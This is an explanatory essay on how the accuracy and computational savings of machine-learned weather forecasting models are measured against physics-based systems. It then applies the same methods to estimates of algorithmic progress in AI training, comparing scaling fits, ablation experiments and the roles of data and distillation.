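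ECMWF began running AIFS daily on 25 February 2025 and added an ensemble of 51 forecasts on 1 July, according to *AI and physics-based weather forecasting* (2026). It released second versions of both on 12 May 2026. NOAA adapted GraphCast's design and trained its model first on ERA5, then on analyses from both ECMWF and NOAA. *WP-MIP* (McTaggart-Cowan, Magnusson and colleagues, 2026) describes this model and those of other centers. Google moved on to WeatherNext 2 and, in September 2026, to WeatherNext 3. *WeatherNext 3* (2026) describes the gap between ECMWF's physics-based ensemble and the learned models as "generally quite large".

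### Current scores

Haiden and Chevallier report in *Forecast performance 2025* that AIFS forecasts several days ahead typically have 5 to 15% lower errors than those of ECMWF's physics-based model, for most quantities near the ground and higher up. For rain and snow, the improvement is about 10%, equivalent to forecasting half a day to one day further ahead with the same accuracy. Clare, Hahner and colleagues report in *Implementation of AIFS v2* that the 2026 version also forecasts ocean waves, with about 10% lower errors in wave height.

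In a presentation to its users, ECMWF (2026) describes the overall gain as similar to ten years of research and development, which at the usual rate would add a full day of range. But the lead that ECMWF reported in 2025 for large-scale forecasts was about a third of a day, or three to four years of progress. The ten-year figure therefore fits forecasts of rain and waves better than the standard large-scale scores.

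The physics-based model still has advantages. AIFS predicts the positions of tropical cyclones better but tends to underestimate their strength. It also forecasts fewer variables and uses a 31 km grid, compared with 9 km for the physics-based model. The first version of its ensemble was worse for temperature at 100 hPa, about 16 km up. Clare and colleagues report that the second version of the single forecast gained three days of range at around that height, so this weakness may not last.

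Learned models that produce a single forecast still tend to make it too smooth. McTaggart-Cowan and colleagues found that every such model they compared had too little wind energy at scales below about 2,000 km after ten days. China's model had the lowest temperature errors beyond day seven, but its forecasts resembled an ensemble average. Some centers now run a physics-based model and gently pull its large-scale weather toward a learned forecast. Canadian and British models of this kind had errors close to those of ECMWF's physics-based model while keeping much more realistic detail.

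Researchers disagree about whether learned models can forecast unprecedented weather. Zhang and colleagues found that three single-forecast models underestimated how often records fell and by how much. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, argue that this test was unfair because even a perfect forecast of the average outcome will be too low if we look only at days that turned out to be extreme. They instead tested four learned ensembles over land in 2022, counting false alarms as well as missed records. Measured against ERA5, the learned ensembles beat ECMWF's physics-based one for heat and cold records at almost every lead time. For wind records, their advantage shrank at longer lead times and for records broken by wider margins. The team also returned to single forecasts, for 2020, and found that scoring them against a different analysis could reverse the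 ranking.

### A new model on the same analysis

McTaggart-Cowan and colleagues extended the comparison of learned and physics-based models to other centers. They collected ten-day forecasts for 122 dates in 2024. Some forecasts started from each center's own analysis and others from ECMWF's.

As in the earlier exchanges, all the physics-based models improved when they started from ECMWF's analysis, and the German model then matched ECMWF's for temperature at 500 hPa. The learned models from Canada, Japan and the United States, which all use GraphCast's design, had errors similar to those of ECMWF's physics-based model even when they started from their own centers' analyses. By this score, a learned model gave NOAA roughly the accuracy that Mass had criticized it in 2012 for lacking.

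European data assimilation still mattered, because NOAA's network was trained on ERA5 and ECMWF's analyses. ECMWF's methods contributed through this training instead of through the starting conditions.

The Canadian and American networks' forecasts for three to seven days ahead improved further when they started from ECMWF's analysis. That analysis may be better, but McTaggart-Cowan and colleagues also suggest that the networks may retain a "memory" of the ECMWF analyses they were trained on, and so do better when started from similar ones. They plan to test this with a German network trained on a different dataset.

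A machine-learned weather model can do worse with a more accurate analysis if that analysis differs from the ones it was trained on. ECMWF's upgrade of May 2026 made the analysis more accurate, but the first version of AIFS made worse forecasts from it, with errors in temperature near the ground rising by up to 20%. Training AIFS further on the new analyses recovered nearly all of the lost accuracy. An exchange experiment before this retraining would have wrongly suggested that the older analysis was better.

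*Domain-Adaptive Data Assimilation for Global AI Weather Forecasting* (2026) adjusted the starting conditions to suit a learned model, which then made smaller errors than when it started from the American analysis. Most of the errors fell even without observations from after the start time. The quality of a set of starting conditions therefore depends partly on the model that uses it.

### How much computation a learned forecast saves

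*Robustness of AI-based weather forecasts in a changing climate* (Rackow, Koldunov and colleagues, 2024) estimates that a trained model needs 1,000 to 10,000 times less computing time and energy per forecast than a physics-based one. *Beyond Resolution* (2025) gives a figure of about 1,000 times less energy for AIFS. These figures exclude everything done before the forecast, including training the model.

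Subramanian and colleagues provide enough detail for a fuller account of one network. It has 204 million parameters, took 6 × 10¹⁹ operations to train, roughly matched GraphCast's accuracy for 2020 and beat ECMWF's physics-based single forecast. The network divides the map into 64,800 patches, and each six-hour step takes about two operations per parameter per patch. The cost of a forecast is therefore

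ten-day forecast ≈ 2 × 204 million × 64,800 × 40 ≈ 1.1 × 10¹⁵ operations

Training takes about three times as many operations per step. With that adjustment, the same rule comes within 3% of the paper's training figure for a larger network. Training the 204-million-parameter network took as much computation as making 57,000 ten-day forecasts with it.

The saving in operations is probably much smaller than the saving in time and energy. ECMWF's 9 km model has about 6.3 million columns with 137 layers each and takes 1,920 time steps to forecast ten days, so it makes 1.7 trillion grid-cell updates. If the network used 1,000 times fewer operations, each update would have to take more than 600,000 operations, which is implausibly many. Much of the saving in time and energy must come from running the network on graphics processors, which perform more operations per second and per unit of energy.

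The computation behind the reanalysis is harder to estimate. The network learned from ERA5's record for 1979 to 2016, or 1,388 ten-day periods. By the factor-of-eight rule, a forecast on ERA5's 31 km grid takes about 1/41 of the computation of one on a 9 km grid, so running the model once through those years would take as much computation as 34 ten-day forecasts at 9 km. But 4D-Var needs about 100 model iterations per window, and *GenCast* (2023) notes that ERA5 also ran ten assimilations at half the resolution. If every iteration had used the full grid of its run, the total would be about 7,600 forecasts. This is probably an overestimate, because 4D-Var does most of its iterations on a coarser grid.

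Suppose a center runs this network on the schedule of ECMWF's learned ensemble, with 51 forecasts four times a day, and each analysis takes as much computation as one physics-based forecast. The table totals the first year's computation in units of one 9 km physics-based forecast. It uses the thousandfold saving in time and energy, and the high estimate for the reanalysis.

| What is counted | Physics-based ensemble | Learned ensemble | Saving |
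|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts only | 74,460 | 74 | 1,000-fold |
| Forecasts and training | 74,460 | 131 | 570-fold |
| Forecasts, training and new analyses | 75,920 | 1,591 | 48-fold |
| All of these and the reanalysis | 75,920 | 9,232 | 8-fold |

The new analyses reduce the saving so much because both systems need them. If the center made only one forecast from each analysis, the saving would be at most twofold, however little computing the network used. With 51 forecasts from each analysis, the saving returns to about 50-fold in the second year if the network needs no retraining.

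Counting the whole ERA5 reanalysis toward one network's computation overstates that network's share, since ECMWF produced ERA5 mainly for climate research and many groups have trained models on it. But leaving it out ignores an essential input. The table also omits the computation used to find a good design, which can far exceed the final training run. The experiments in *Scaling Laws of Global Weather Models* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used more than 430,000 processor-hours, while the final run for the 204-million-parameter network took about 190 on an older type of processor.

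### Observations and physics in the training data

ERA5 used about 570,000 observations a day in late 1978. At that rate, it would have used about eight billion over the 38 years of training data, and the real number was much higher. The reanalysis also contains winds and other quantities that nobody measured. 4D-Var inferred them with the physics-based model, and the network learned from them as if they were observations.

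This makes it hard to divide the credit for accuracy. If ECMWF went back to its physics-based model, it would lose the 5 to 15% improvement. If it kept the network but had no reanalysis or earlier analyses to train it on, it would probably lose more than that, because networks trained on observations alone are still less accurate than physics-based systems. Each input therefore appears responsible for the whole gain, just as correcting the weight given to the thermometer was useful only if the thermometer was there.

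The comparison with ECMWF in Subramanian and colleagues' test also slightly favors the network, because its forecasts start from ERA5, which includes observations that arrive late. AIFS does not have this advantage in daily use.

### Forecasts straight from observations

Some groups are trying to make forecasts without the conventional analysis, but a system that does this may still depend on a reanalysis for training.

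| System | Trained to reproduce | Starts from |
|---|---|---|
| AIFS | ERA5 and ECMWF analyses | ECMWF's analysis |
| HealDA with a learned forecast model | ERA5 | Observations |
| FuXiWeather2 | ERA5 and observations | Observations |
| ECMWF's AI-DOP | Observations | Observations |

*HealDA* (2026) describes a network that converts a short window of observations into an estimate of the atmosphere's state without using an earlier forecast. The network replaces 4D-Var in daily use, but it was trained to reproduce the ERA5 reanalysis, which was produced with 4D-Var. *FuXiWeather2* (2026) adds raw observations to the training targets so that its network can correct some of the reanalysis's errors.

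ECMWF's AI-DOP (direct observation prediction) goes furthest, learning to predict future observations from past ones without using analysis or reanalysis at any stage. ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026) describes a real-time prototype that can issue a forecast within minutes of receiving the latest observations. ECMWF runs it daily on grids of about 100 and 30 km, so far with only some of the available observations.

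*Skillful high-resolution weather forecasting independent of physical models* (2026), from Microsoft, reports that end-to-end models driven by observations still have a "significant performance gap" compared with the physics-based systems in daily use. ECMWF also told its users in 2026 that standalone learned systems were not yet proven in operation, and that 4D-Var remained critical to both physics-based and machine-learned forecasts.

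The gap suggests that conventional assimilation is still valuable, but it does not measure how valuable, because AI-DOP uses fewer observations than 4D-Var and has no complete map of the atmosphere to learn from. A fairer test would give both systems the same observations, then run the same forecast model from each system's estimate of the atmosphere.

The AI-DOP prototype also keeps one of assimilation's main ideas by carrying its estimate forward as it works through the latest 30 hours of observations in six-hour steps. *Why we should condition denoising diffusion generative models on windows of past* (2026) describes a research version that uses a two-day window and also builds up an estimate of the full state in "warm-up" cycles. Both need earlier observations because the latest ones leave gaps. In the thermometer example, ignoring the short forecast raises the error variance only from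 0.8 to 1, but over an ocean with no thermometer, the estimate depends entirely on earlier information.

### Varying model size, data and computation

Developers can retrain a network with one input changed, which is far easier than rerunning the history of a physics-based system. Yu and colleagues did this with five designs on ERA5 and measured the squared error of six-hour forecasts. The error L fell with the number of training samples D according to

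L = αD^(−β)

For Microsoft's Aurora, the exponent β was 0.51, so ten times as many samples cut the error by a factor of 3.2. For GraphCast, β was 0.36 and the factor was 2.3. These exponents do not measure the value of a longer weather record, because D includes every repeat of a sample during training, and for a network of fixed size, processing ten times as many samples also takes ten times the training compute.

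Subramanian and colleagues held training compute fixed and varied how it was divided between model size and number of samples. When compute is limited, a large network can be trained on too few samples, while a small network cannot make full use of many. They found that with ten times the compute, it is best to make the network 3.8 times as large and train it on 2.7 times as many samples. Yu and colleagues favored using more of the added compute for longer training.

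This pattern held up to 6 × 10¹⁹ operations. Subramanian and colleagues then trained two larger networks with 5 and 37.5 times as much compute, and both had higher errors than the trend predicted. These networks had trained on the same 38 years of data about 6 and 14 times, and had most likely begun to fit details that did not carry over to other years. More computing power was no longer a good substitute for new data. Still, 38 years is very little compared with an old estimate, cited in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (2026), that skillful forecasting from data alone would need about 10³⁰ years of it.

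In the same study, Subramanian and colleagues estimate that training GraphCast took about 10²¹ operations, 17 times as many as training their network of similar accuracy. This compute-equivalent gain of 17 is somewhat overstated, because GraphCast had more training on long forecasts and stayed slightly ahead at long lead times. The difference in training time was much larger. GraphCast took about four weeks on 32 chips, while the newer network took six hours on 32 comparable chips. A likely reason is that GraphCast's design makes poor use of the hardware. In tests by Yu and colleagues, it used only about 1% of a processor's peak speed, compared with 37% for Aurora's design. A gain in training time therefore includes how well a design suits the hardware, which a count of operations leaves out.

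Advice about the design itself is less consistent. Yu and colleagues found that wide networks with few layers did better than narrow ones with many, while Subramanian and colleagues found little difference, with a slight advantage for more layers. ECMWF researchers got a substantial improvement from a wider version of AIFS, according to *Hybrid weather prediction using spectral nudging toward machine-learning forecasts* (2026).

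Neither scaling study varied the length of the record or the quality of the reanalysis. Varying them would show more directly how much the networks inherit. ECMWF's *ERA6 reanalysis is in production* (2026) says the first part of ERA6, covering 2007 onward, should appear toward the end of 2027. Researchers could then test the effect of reanalysis quality by training identical networks on ERA5 and ERA6 for the same years. Any difference in accuracy would come from the newer reanalysis, including its extra observations.

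### Learned models on the weather of earlier decades

Rackow and colleagues ran AIFS, GraphCast and Pangu-Weather for every day of 1955, long before the models' training period. The forecasts of near-ground temperature were skillful but worse than those for 2023. The AIFS and GraphCast forecasts also warmed by about 0.3 °C over ten days, toward the climate of the training data.

The lower accuracy in 1955 could come from the colder climate or from poorer starting conditions, which were based on far fewer observations. A third set of forecasts helps to separate these causes. It started from a simulation of 2049 in which the world was about 1.5 °C warmer than in 2023 and the starting state was known exactly. The errors were about the same as for 2023, although two of the models drifted toward the cooler climate they were trained on. An unfamiliar climate alone therefore has little effect on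 these scores, which suggests that the lower accuracy in 1955 came from the poorer starting conditions.

The 2049 test was somewhat easy, though, because the simulation used a version of ECMWF's physics-based model, and AIFS and GraphCast had both been trained partly on output from ECMWF's system. For the first two days, AIFS was more accurate in the simulated 2049 than in the real 2023. Rackow and colleagues suggest that it was partly emulating ECMWF's model.

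Other studies have found similar drifts in predictions of today's weather. *Forecasting the Future with Yesterday's Climate* (2025) reports that three learned weather and climate models predicted northern winters over land that were too cold, with temperatures typical of 15 to 20 years earlier. In the two weather models, the bias was strongest for the hottest temperatures.

Learned models need little enough computing power to run on many past years, but comparing scores from different periods requires care. *Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access* (2026) tested several of them on the Indian monsoons of 1965 to 1978. Adding those years to recent ones made the models look more skillful because the baseline, a seasonal average, did worse over the longer period.

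## The same methods applied to algorithmic progress in AI

Researchers who try to separate the causes of AI progress use many of the same study designs as meteorologists, including fitting models to historical data and testing one change at a time. Their estimates of how quickly better methods reduce the compute needed for a given capability range from less than twofold to sixtyfold a year.

### Compute-equivalent gain

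Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations it takes to train an AI model. As with ECMWF's semi-Lagrangian scheme, researchers can express other improvements as the increase in compute that would have had the same effect, called the compute-equivalent gain. Suppose last year's method took 8 × 10²⁰ operations to reach a certain test score and this year's takes 2 × 10²⁰. The compute-equivalent gain is 4. If the gain is the same at larger scales, a developer using the new method with 8 × 10²⁰ operations gets the performance that the old one would have reached with 3.2 × 10²¹.

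Algorithmic progress is the fall over time in the compute needed for a given capability. A fourfold gain every year, for example, halves the compute needed every six months. Researchers usually can't observe algorithmic progress directly, so they count every improvement that compute does not explain. Most estimates therefore include better training data as well as better algorithms. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) compares this to the way economists estimate productivity, as the economic growth left over after accounting for growth in measured inputs.

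### Fits to the historical record

The best-known estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. Their method resembles the regression on NOAA's computing power, and Neil Thompson worked on both studies. They collected more than 200 test results for language models from 2012 to 2023. Each result is a loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next word of a text. They fitted an equation of the form

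L = E + A/(N × q_N)^α + B/(D × q_D)^β

Here L is the loss, N the number of parameters, D the amount of training text, and E the loss that even a perfect model would have. The factors q_N and q_D represent better methods. If q_N is 2, a model performs as if it had twice as many parameters. Ho and colleagues assumed that both factors grow by a constant percentage each year, so their fit, unlike the NOAA regression, includes the date as well as the inputs.

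They found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly five to 14 months. Growth in compute contributed even more to the overall improvement. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) gives the result as a gain of about 22,000-fold from 2012 to 2023, or 2.5-fold a year. Halving every eight months would be 2.8-fold a year and about 93,000-fold over the same period, so the two summaries of the same estimate don't quite agree.

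Like NOAA's computing capacity, the training compute of notable models grew steadily, by about 4.1-fold a year, so much of the evidence for separating the effect of compute from that of algorithms has to come from models of different sizes released around the same time. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, objects that these models may also differ in the quality of their algorithms, which the data do not record. If developers choose how much compute to use partly based on that quality, the fit gives a wrong estimate of algorithmic progress.

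For example, suppose a tenfold increase in compute adds 10 points to a test score. Over one year, the leading developers gain 6 points by using four times as much compute and another 5 by improving their algorithms. The true compute-equivalent gain is 10^(5/10), or 3.2-fold. To estimate it, we compare two developers at the start of the year, one with ten times the compute of the other, and assume that their algorithms are equally good.

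| Larger developer's algorithms | Difference in score | Estimated yearly gain from algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Equally good | 10 points | 3.2-fold |
| Better by 5 points | 15 points | 1.4-fold |
| Worse by 5 points | 5 points | 40-fold |

This comparison underestimates algorithmic progress if better-funded developers also have better algorithms, because it then credits compute with some of the algorithms' effect. In weather forecasting, ECMWF similarly had both a finer grid and better data assimilation than the US center. The comparison overestimates progress if developers with better algorithms use less compute. Anson Ho, the 2024 study's lead author, accepted the objection in a February 2026 newsletter from the research group Epoch AI and wrote that the true rate could be as much as nine times slower than his estimate.

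One remedy is to measure the effect of compute on models that differ only in size. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, did this after solving another problem, which is that most tests become too easy within a year or two. They used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests to place all the models on one scale of capability. They then assumed that

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

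and estimated k within three families of Meta's Llama models. Meta trained the models in each family with the same algorithms and data but different amounts of compute, so the comparison resembles Buizza's test of one weather model on six grids. Once k is known, any further rise in capability counts as a rise in b. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, and the average k was 0.168, which gives e^(0.297/0.168), or about sixfold progress a year.

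The estimates differ among the three families, though. k was 0.18, 0.20 and 0.12, and the corresponding yearly gains were about 5-fold, 4-fold and 20-fold. A low k raises the estimate both because less of the yearly improvement is attributed to compute and because each remaining unit of capability is equivalent to more compute. With statistical uncertainty included, the range is 1- to 50-fold.

Other researchers measure how quickly the compute needed to match an existing capability falls. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), draws a line for each level of capability through the models that successively reached it with the least compute between 2023 and 2025. The compute needed falls 16-fold a year on the median line and about 60-fold a year on an average with subjective weights.

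The table compares these results with Ho's overall judgment from February 2026. The range in the table's first row is wider than the published range because Ho later recalculated it with updated data.

| What the estimate covers | Yearly gain | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on text, 2012–2023 | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 |
| Leading models on linked tests | 6-fold | 1 to 50 |
| Catching up with existing capabilities, 2023–2025 | 16- to 60-fold | 2 to 200, for the following year |
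| Ho's judgment, all training | 10-fold | 2 to 50 |

The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. The first covers only pretraining, the main training run on large amounts of text. The later ones include some of the gains from post-training, in which developers train the model further, for example to reason at length before it answers. Catching up is also probably easier than reaching a capability first, because later developers know it is possible and can learn from earlier models. When *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* followed the models with the best algorithms instead of the most capable models, its central estimate rose from sixfold to ninefold.

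Small samples add a lot of noise. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. According to the Epoch AI article, a line through these two models implies progress of 5¹² a year, or 244 million-fold. The choice of performance threshold can matter just as much. For image recognition, *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) found a halving time of 7.7 months at 60% accuracy, or about threefold a year, but only 0.7 months at 88%, or about 250,000-fold a year.

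Ho still thinks algorithms probably improve severalfold a year, because different methods support at least that much. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, for example, took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 but did far better on a test of general knowledge, which suggests a gain of two- to fivefold a year. But Ho finds his own estimate of tenfold a year hard to explain. It would make DeepSeek-V3 about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier, and the two designs don't look different enough for that.

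### Trials of single improvements

Gundlach and colleagues looked for the source of these gains by experiment. They mostly put old parts back into a modern model, a method called ablation, whereas weather centers add upgrades to an existing system. Their model was a small Transformer with 3.6 million parameters. Most language models now use this type of neural network, which Google researchers introduced in 2017. For each version, they tuned the size of the training steps and measured the compute needed to reach a fixed loss.

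Most of the gains were small. The largest, 1.87-fold, came from rescaling the numbers in the network before each layer instead of after it. A newer method of adjusting the parameters gave a 1.67-fold gain, and a newer way of representing word order gave a 1.44-fold gain. Different schedules for shrinking the training steps changed the result by less than 5%.

The improvements also overlapped. Multiplying all the separate gains, including the switch from the older LSTM (long short-term memory) network to the Transformer, gives 21.7-fold, but the modern Transformer was only 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM. For four newer components of the Transformer, the product was 3.55-fold, while the combined gain measured from fitted curves was 1.33-fold. This second gap is less certain, because single training runs gave a combined gain of 2.7-fold.

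Gundlach and colleagues compare an ablation to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The car might run worse than the original Model T because its other parts don't suit the old engine. Replacing one part at a time therefore exaggerates how much each part contributed, as in the earlier example of a thermometer with a badly chosen weight. ECMWF's step-by-step trials avoided this problem.

Gundlach and colleagues relied on other studies for three further improvements. They estimated a threefold gain from better data, 1.6-fold from better ways of dividing text into units, and twofold from mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each word. With these included, the total was about 76-fold, far short of 22,000-fold.

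### Gains that grow with compute

Gundlach and colleagues suspected that their models were too small to show the full gain. They trained LSTMs and Transformers of several sizes and found that the Transformer's loss fell faster as compute increased. With C for training compute and 1.9 for the loss that no model can avoid, the fitted curves are

LSTM: loss − 1.9 = 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

Transformer with early components: loss − 1.9 = 74.9 × C^(−0.089)

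To match a Transformer trained with compute C, an LSTM needs compute proportional to C^(0.089/0.067). The Transformer's advantage therefore grows as C^0.33, or 2.1-fold for every tenfold increase in compute. Based on the curves, it is about 14-fold at 10¹⁶ operations and 1,400-fold at 1.3 × 10²², the amount of compute that Gundlach and colleagues use for 2023. The size of the Transformer's improvement depends on scale, as it does for ECMWF's semi-Lagrangian scheme.

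A second such improvement came from dividing compute better between model size and training data. Developers who followed an influential 2020 rule, known as Kaplan scaling, made models too large and trained them on too little text. The 2022 study that introduced the Chinchilla model corrected this by increasing both in equal proportion. According to Gundlach and colleagues' formula, the correction makes training 3.7 times as efficient at the 2023 scale and would make it about 8 times as efficient with ten times the compute. The estimate assumes that developers had been following the 2020 rule, and for many models nobody outside the company knows whether they were.

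Gundlach and colleagues account for the whole gain from 2012 to 2023 as follows. They measure gains in logarithms, so the shares of factors that multiply together can be added.

| Improvement | Gain at the 2023 scale | Share of the logarithmic gain |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer with Kaplan scaling | 352-fold | 72% |
| Kaplan to Chinchilla scaling | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| Improvements that do not depend on scale | 2.6-fold | 12% |
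| Total | 3,360-fold | 100% |

The total is equivalent to 2.1-fold a year and falls short of 22,000 by a factor of 6.5. Better data, improvements the study did not cover, or errors in the fitted curves could explain the gap.

These results make it hard to describe algorithmic progress with a single yearly rate. Suppose a developer adopted the Transformer in 2017, never improved it, and increased its training compute 4.1-fold every year. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM would grow by a factor of 4.1^0.33, or about 1.6, each year. The developer, having invented nothing, would appear to make 60% algorithmic progress a year if the baseline were the LSTM, but none if it were the 2017 Transformer.

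Byrnes (2026) concludes in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that the eight-month halving time is mostly an artifact of this kind. This conclusion goes a little too far, because developers who scaled up did get the larger gain. But the gain would stop growing if compute stopped growing, which a trend in calendar time does not show.

Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which capability is T × min(A, T), where T is training compute and A is the quality of the algorithms. If T is 100, raising A from 10 to 100 increases capability tenfold. Raising A further to 1,000 adds nothing, because there isn't enough compute to use the better algorithms. As long as T is greater than A, the historical record looks the same as in the usual model, where capability is A × T.

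The rate also depends on how much compute is used for training. For a model trained with 10¹⁶ operations, Gundlach and colleagues put the gain over the whole period at perhaps 20-fold, less than the 32-fold improvement in hardware that they expect from ten years of Moore's law. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses only the scale-independent 2.6-fold gain from this work, equivalent to 9% a year, as one of its four estimates of progress. The same experiments can therefore support a yearly gain of either 9% or 110%, depending on whether one assumes that compute grows.

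### How far the experiments reach

The main objection is that the experiments were tiny. According to the Epoch AI article, the LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ operations, so reaching the scale of recent models means extending the curves by five or more factors of ten. Over that range, small errors in the exponents greatly change the estimate. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the difference between the exponents by 25% in either direction, keeping the measured loss at 10¹⁶ operations fixed, the estimated total gain ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. The two scale-dependent improvements still accounted for most of it.

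Trends like these can also break down over much shorter ranges, as happened with the one Subramanian and colleagues found for weather networks. Better tuning of the LSTMs might also narrow the gap, because researchers have spent years learning to scale Transformers but have published little on scaling LSTMs.

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition, provides a check on the earlier experiments at a somewhat larger scale. Contestants train a model of about 124 million parameters to a fixed loss on fixed data as fast as they can. This is much like forecasting old weather again with newer systems, since only the methods improve. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (Gundlach, 2026) estimates from the speedrun's records that the compute needed fell 1.61-fold a year between 2019 and 2026. That is close to the 1.58-fold a year that those experiments imply at around 10¹⁸ operations.

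The agreement is partly a coincidence. The 1.58 is an average for 2012 to 2023 and includes the switch to the Transformer, which the competition's figure leaves out. For 2019 to 2023, the years both cover, the experiments predict a total gain of 2.85-fold and the competition's records imply 6.77-fold. Gundlach suspects that the experiments missed some improvements and that some of the contestants' tricks work only for this task. The competition's gains were slightly larger for small models than for large ones, so not every improvement helps large models more.

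### Better data or better algorithms

The experiments so far held the training data fixed. The researcher Beren Millidge argues that better data explains most of what others call algorithmic progress. Developers once trained on largely unfiltered web pages, but they now filter and rewrite text, generate more with other models, and pay experts to write examples of the tasks they want a model to do. The Epoch AI article describes much of this argument as persuasive and cites the money involved. Surge AI, which produces training data, had more than $1 billion in revenue, and OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data.

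Byrnes reaches a similar view by asking how much progress is left for algorithms to explain. Apart from the Transformer, he credits changes to the core learning algorithm with less than a tenfold improvement since 2018. As a check, he considers nanochat, a small model by Andrej Karpathy that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training it costs $73, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019. Byrnes suggests that the 600-fold saving might consist of 6-fold from cheaper hardware, 5-fold from learning algorithms, 2.5-fold from more efficient software and 8-fold from data. The factors are guesses that he chose to fit the total, so they show only that his account is possible.

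In reply, Gundlach separates the quality of the data from how developers use it. Karpathy matched the largest GPT-2 on one test with fewer than 30 billion words or word fragments of filtered educational text, while OpenAI had used about 100 billion. This apparent three- to fourfold gain from better data would have been smaller if OpenAI had collected more text of the same quality instead of going through a small dataset many times, because repeated text is less useful than new text. Gundlach estimates that better quality alone gave a two- to fourfold gain over the period.

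The estimated role of data also depends on how researchers measure performance, and studies based on loss will tend to find a smaller role than studies based on test scores. Loss is a poor way to compare datasets, because a model trained on one kind of text predicts that kind better. Scoring a weather forecast against the forecasting center's own analysis has a similar problem. Test scores avoid this problem, but they are higher when the training data resembles the test. Gundlach suspects that educational text helps partly for this reason, and finds Millidge's view more convincing for specialized tests, such as those in advanced mathematics.

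Some of the new data also contains the results of earlier computation. In distillation, a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. The Epoch AI article gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of BERT's capability and took 3% of the compute to train. Ignoring the small loss of capability, this is a compute-equivalent gain of 33. But DistilBERT could not exist without BERT. If training BERT takes 100 units of compute, training both takes 103. If ten small models learn from BERT, each accounts for 13 units, including its share of BERT's training, and the gain is about eightfold.

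The same question arises when models train on text generated by other models, and when weather networks train on ERA5. Most estimates count only the compute of the final training run, so they treat the benefit of the earlier model's compute as algorithmic progress. A developer who can download the larger model does get the full saving, but a developer at the frontier has no larger model to learn from and can't reach a higher level of capability through distillation alone. Distillation is probably another reason why estimates of catch-up progress are so high, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* excluded distilled models because of this problem. But Ho notes that estimates remain high even in studies that tried to exclude such models, so distillation can't be the whole explanation.

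### Exchanging old and new recipes and data

Collecting more historical data may not settle these disputes. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, October 2026) proves that when a system and its method of improvement change together, their history cannot be used to identify the effect of either one. The proof concerns AI systems that modify themselves, including the procedure that proposes the modifications.

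Let g(s, I) be the expected gain when improver I works on a system in state s. If the state always determines the improver, φ(s), then we observe only values of g(s, φ(s)) and never see how a different improver would have done from the same state. The record would be the same if the choice of improver made no difference, so we can't learn whether it matters by recording more runs of this kind.

In their example, two states, A and B, have the same test score, but any improver gains 0.1 from A and 0.8 from B. If an early improver works on A and a later one on B, the later one looks eight times as good, although both are equally effective. Comparing systems with equal scores therefore isn't enough.

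A swap test does help. In this test, researchers give the earlier and later improvers the same starting system and the same budget, following the same logic as exchanging starting conditions between weather models. Chen and colleagues examined 26 studies that claimed a better improver and found that only four had run such a test.

The proof assumes that each state occurs with only one improver. The history of AI as a whole doesn't always fit this assumption, because developers sometimes train new models on old data, as in the NanoGPT competition. But the leading models of each year usually combine that year's training recipe (the model design and training method) with that year's data and more compute than before, so their history comes close to the case in the proof.

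Training old recipes on new data and new recipes on old data, at several scales, would separate these inputs. It would supply the combination missing from Bengtsson's comparison of old and new forecast systems. Two recipes, two datasets and three amounts of compute would require 12 training runs, plus the runs needed to tune each combination.

Patel and Han (2026), in *pretraining progress is mostly data*, ran a small version of this experiment. They chose one public recipe and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained a model on each of the 49 combinations using 3.16 × 10¹⁸ operations. For some combinations, they also trained models using 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ operations. They scored the models on ten fairly easy sets of questions, mostly multiple-choice.

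At 10¹⁹ operations, newer data helped as much as a 12-fold increase in compute, and newer recipes helped as much as a 3.7-fold increase. The sum of one fixed effect for each recipe and one for each dataset accounted for 88% of the variation in scores across the grid. Patel and Han concluded that the two kinds of improvement were mostly independent.

Their own figures suggest more overlap than that. If the gains were independent, the 12-fold gain from newer data and the 3.7-fold gain from the newer recipe would multiply to 44-fold. Patel and Han measured a combined gain of 1.57-fold a year, or 15-fold over six years. The 88% could occur despite this overlap, because differences between datasets may produce most of the variation in scores. If both separate gains are measured from the 2019 combination, newer data contributes 12-fold when added first but only about 4-fold when added after the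 newer recipe. Data therefore accounts for more than half of the logarithmic gain in either order, with a share of 92% if added first, 52% if added second, and a Shapley average of 72%.

The result also depends on the test and the scale. The Pile dataset did worse than the 2019 dataset, probably because its scientific papers, computer code and legal opinions are of little use for everyday questions. Patel and Han trained each combination in the grid only once and did not test synthetic data or post-training. They also point out that many changes to recipes were meant to keep very large training runs stable, which doesn't help a small run.

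Other experiments vary two of the three inputs. *DataDecide* (2025) tests whether results from small models can predict which data will be best for larger ones, using 25 datasets and 14 model sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters. It does not compare recipes from different years. Gundlach and colleagues varied the recipe and the scale but kept the data fixed.

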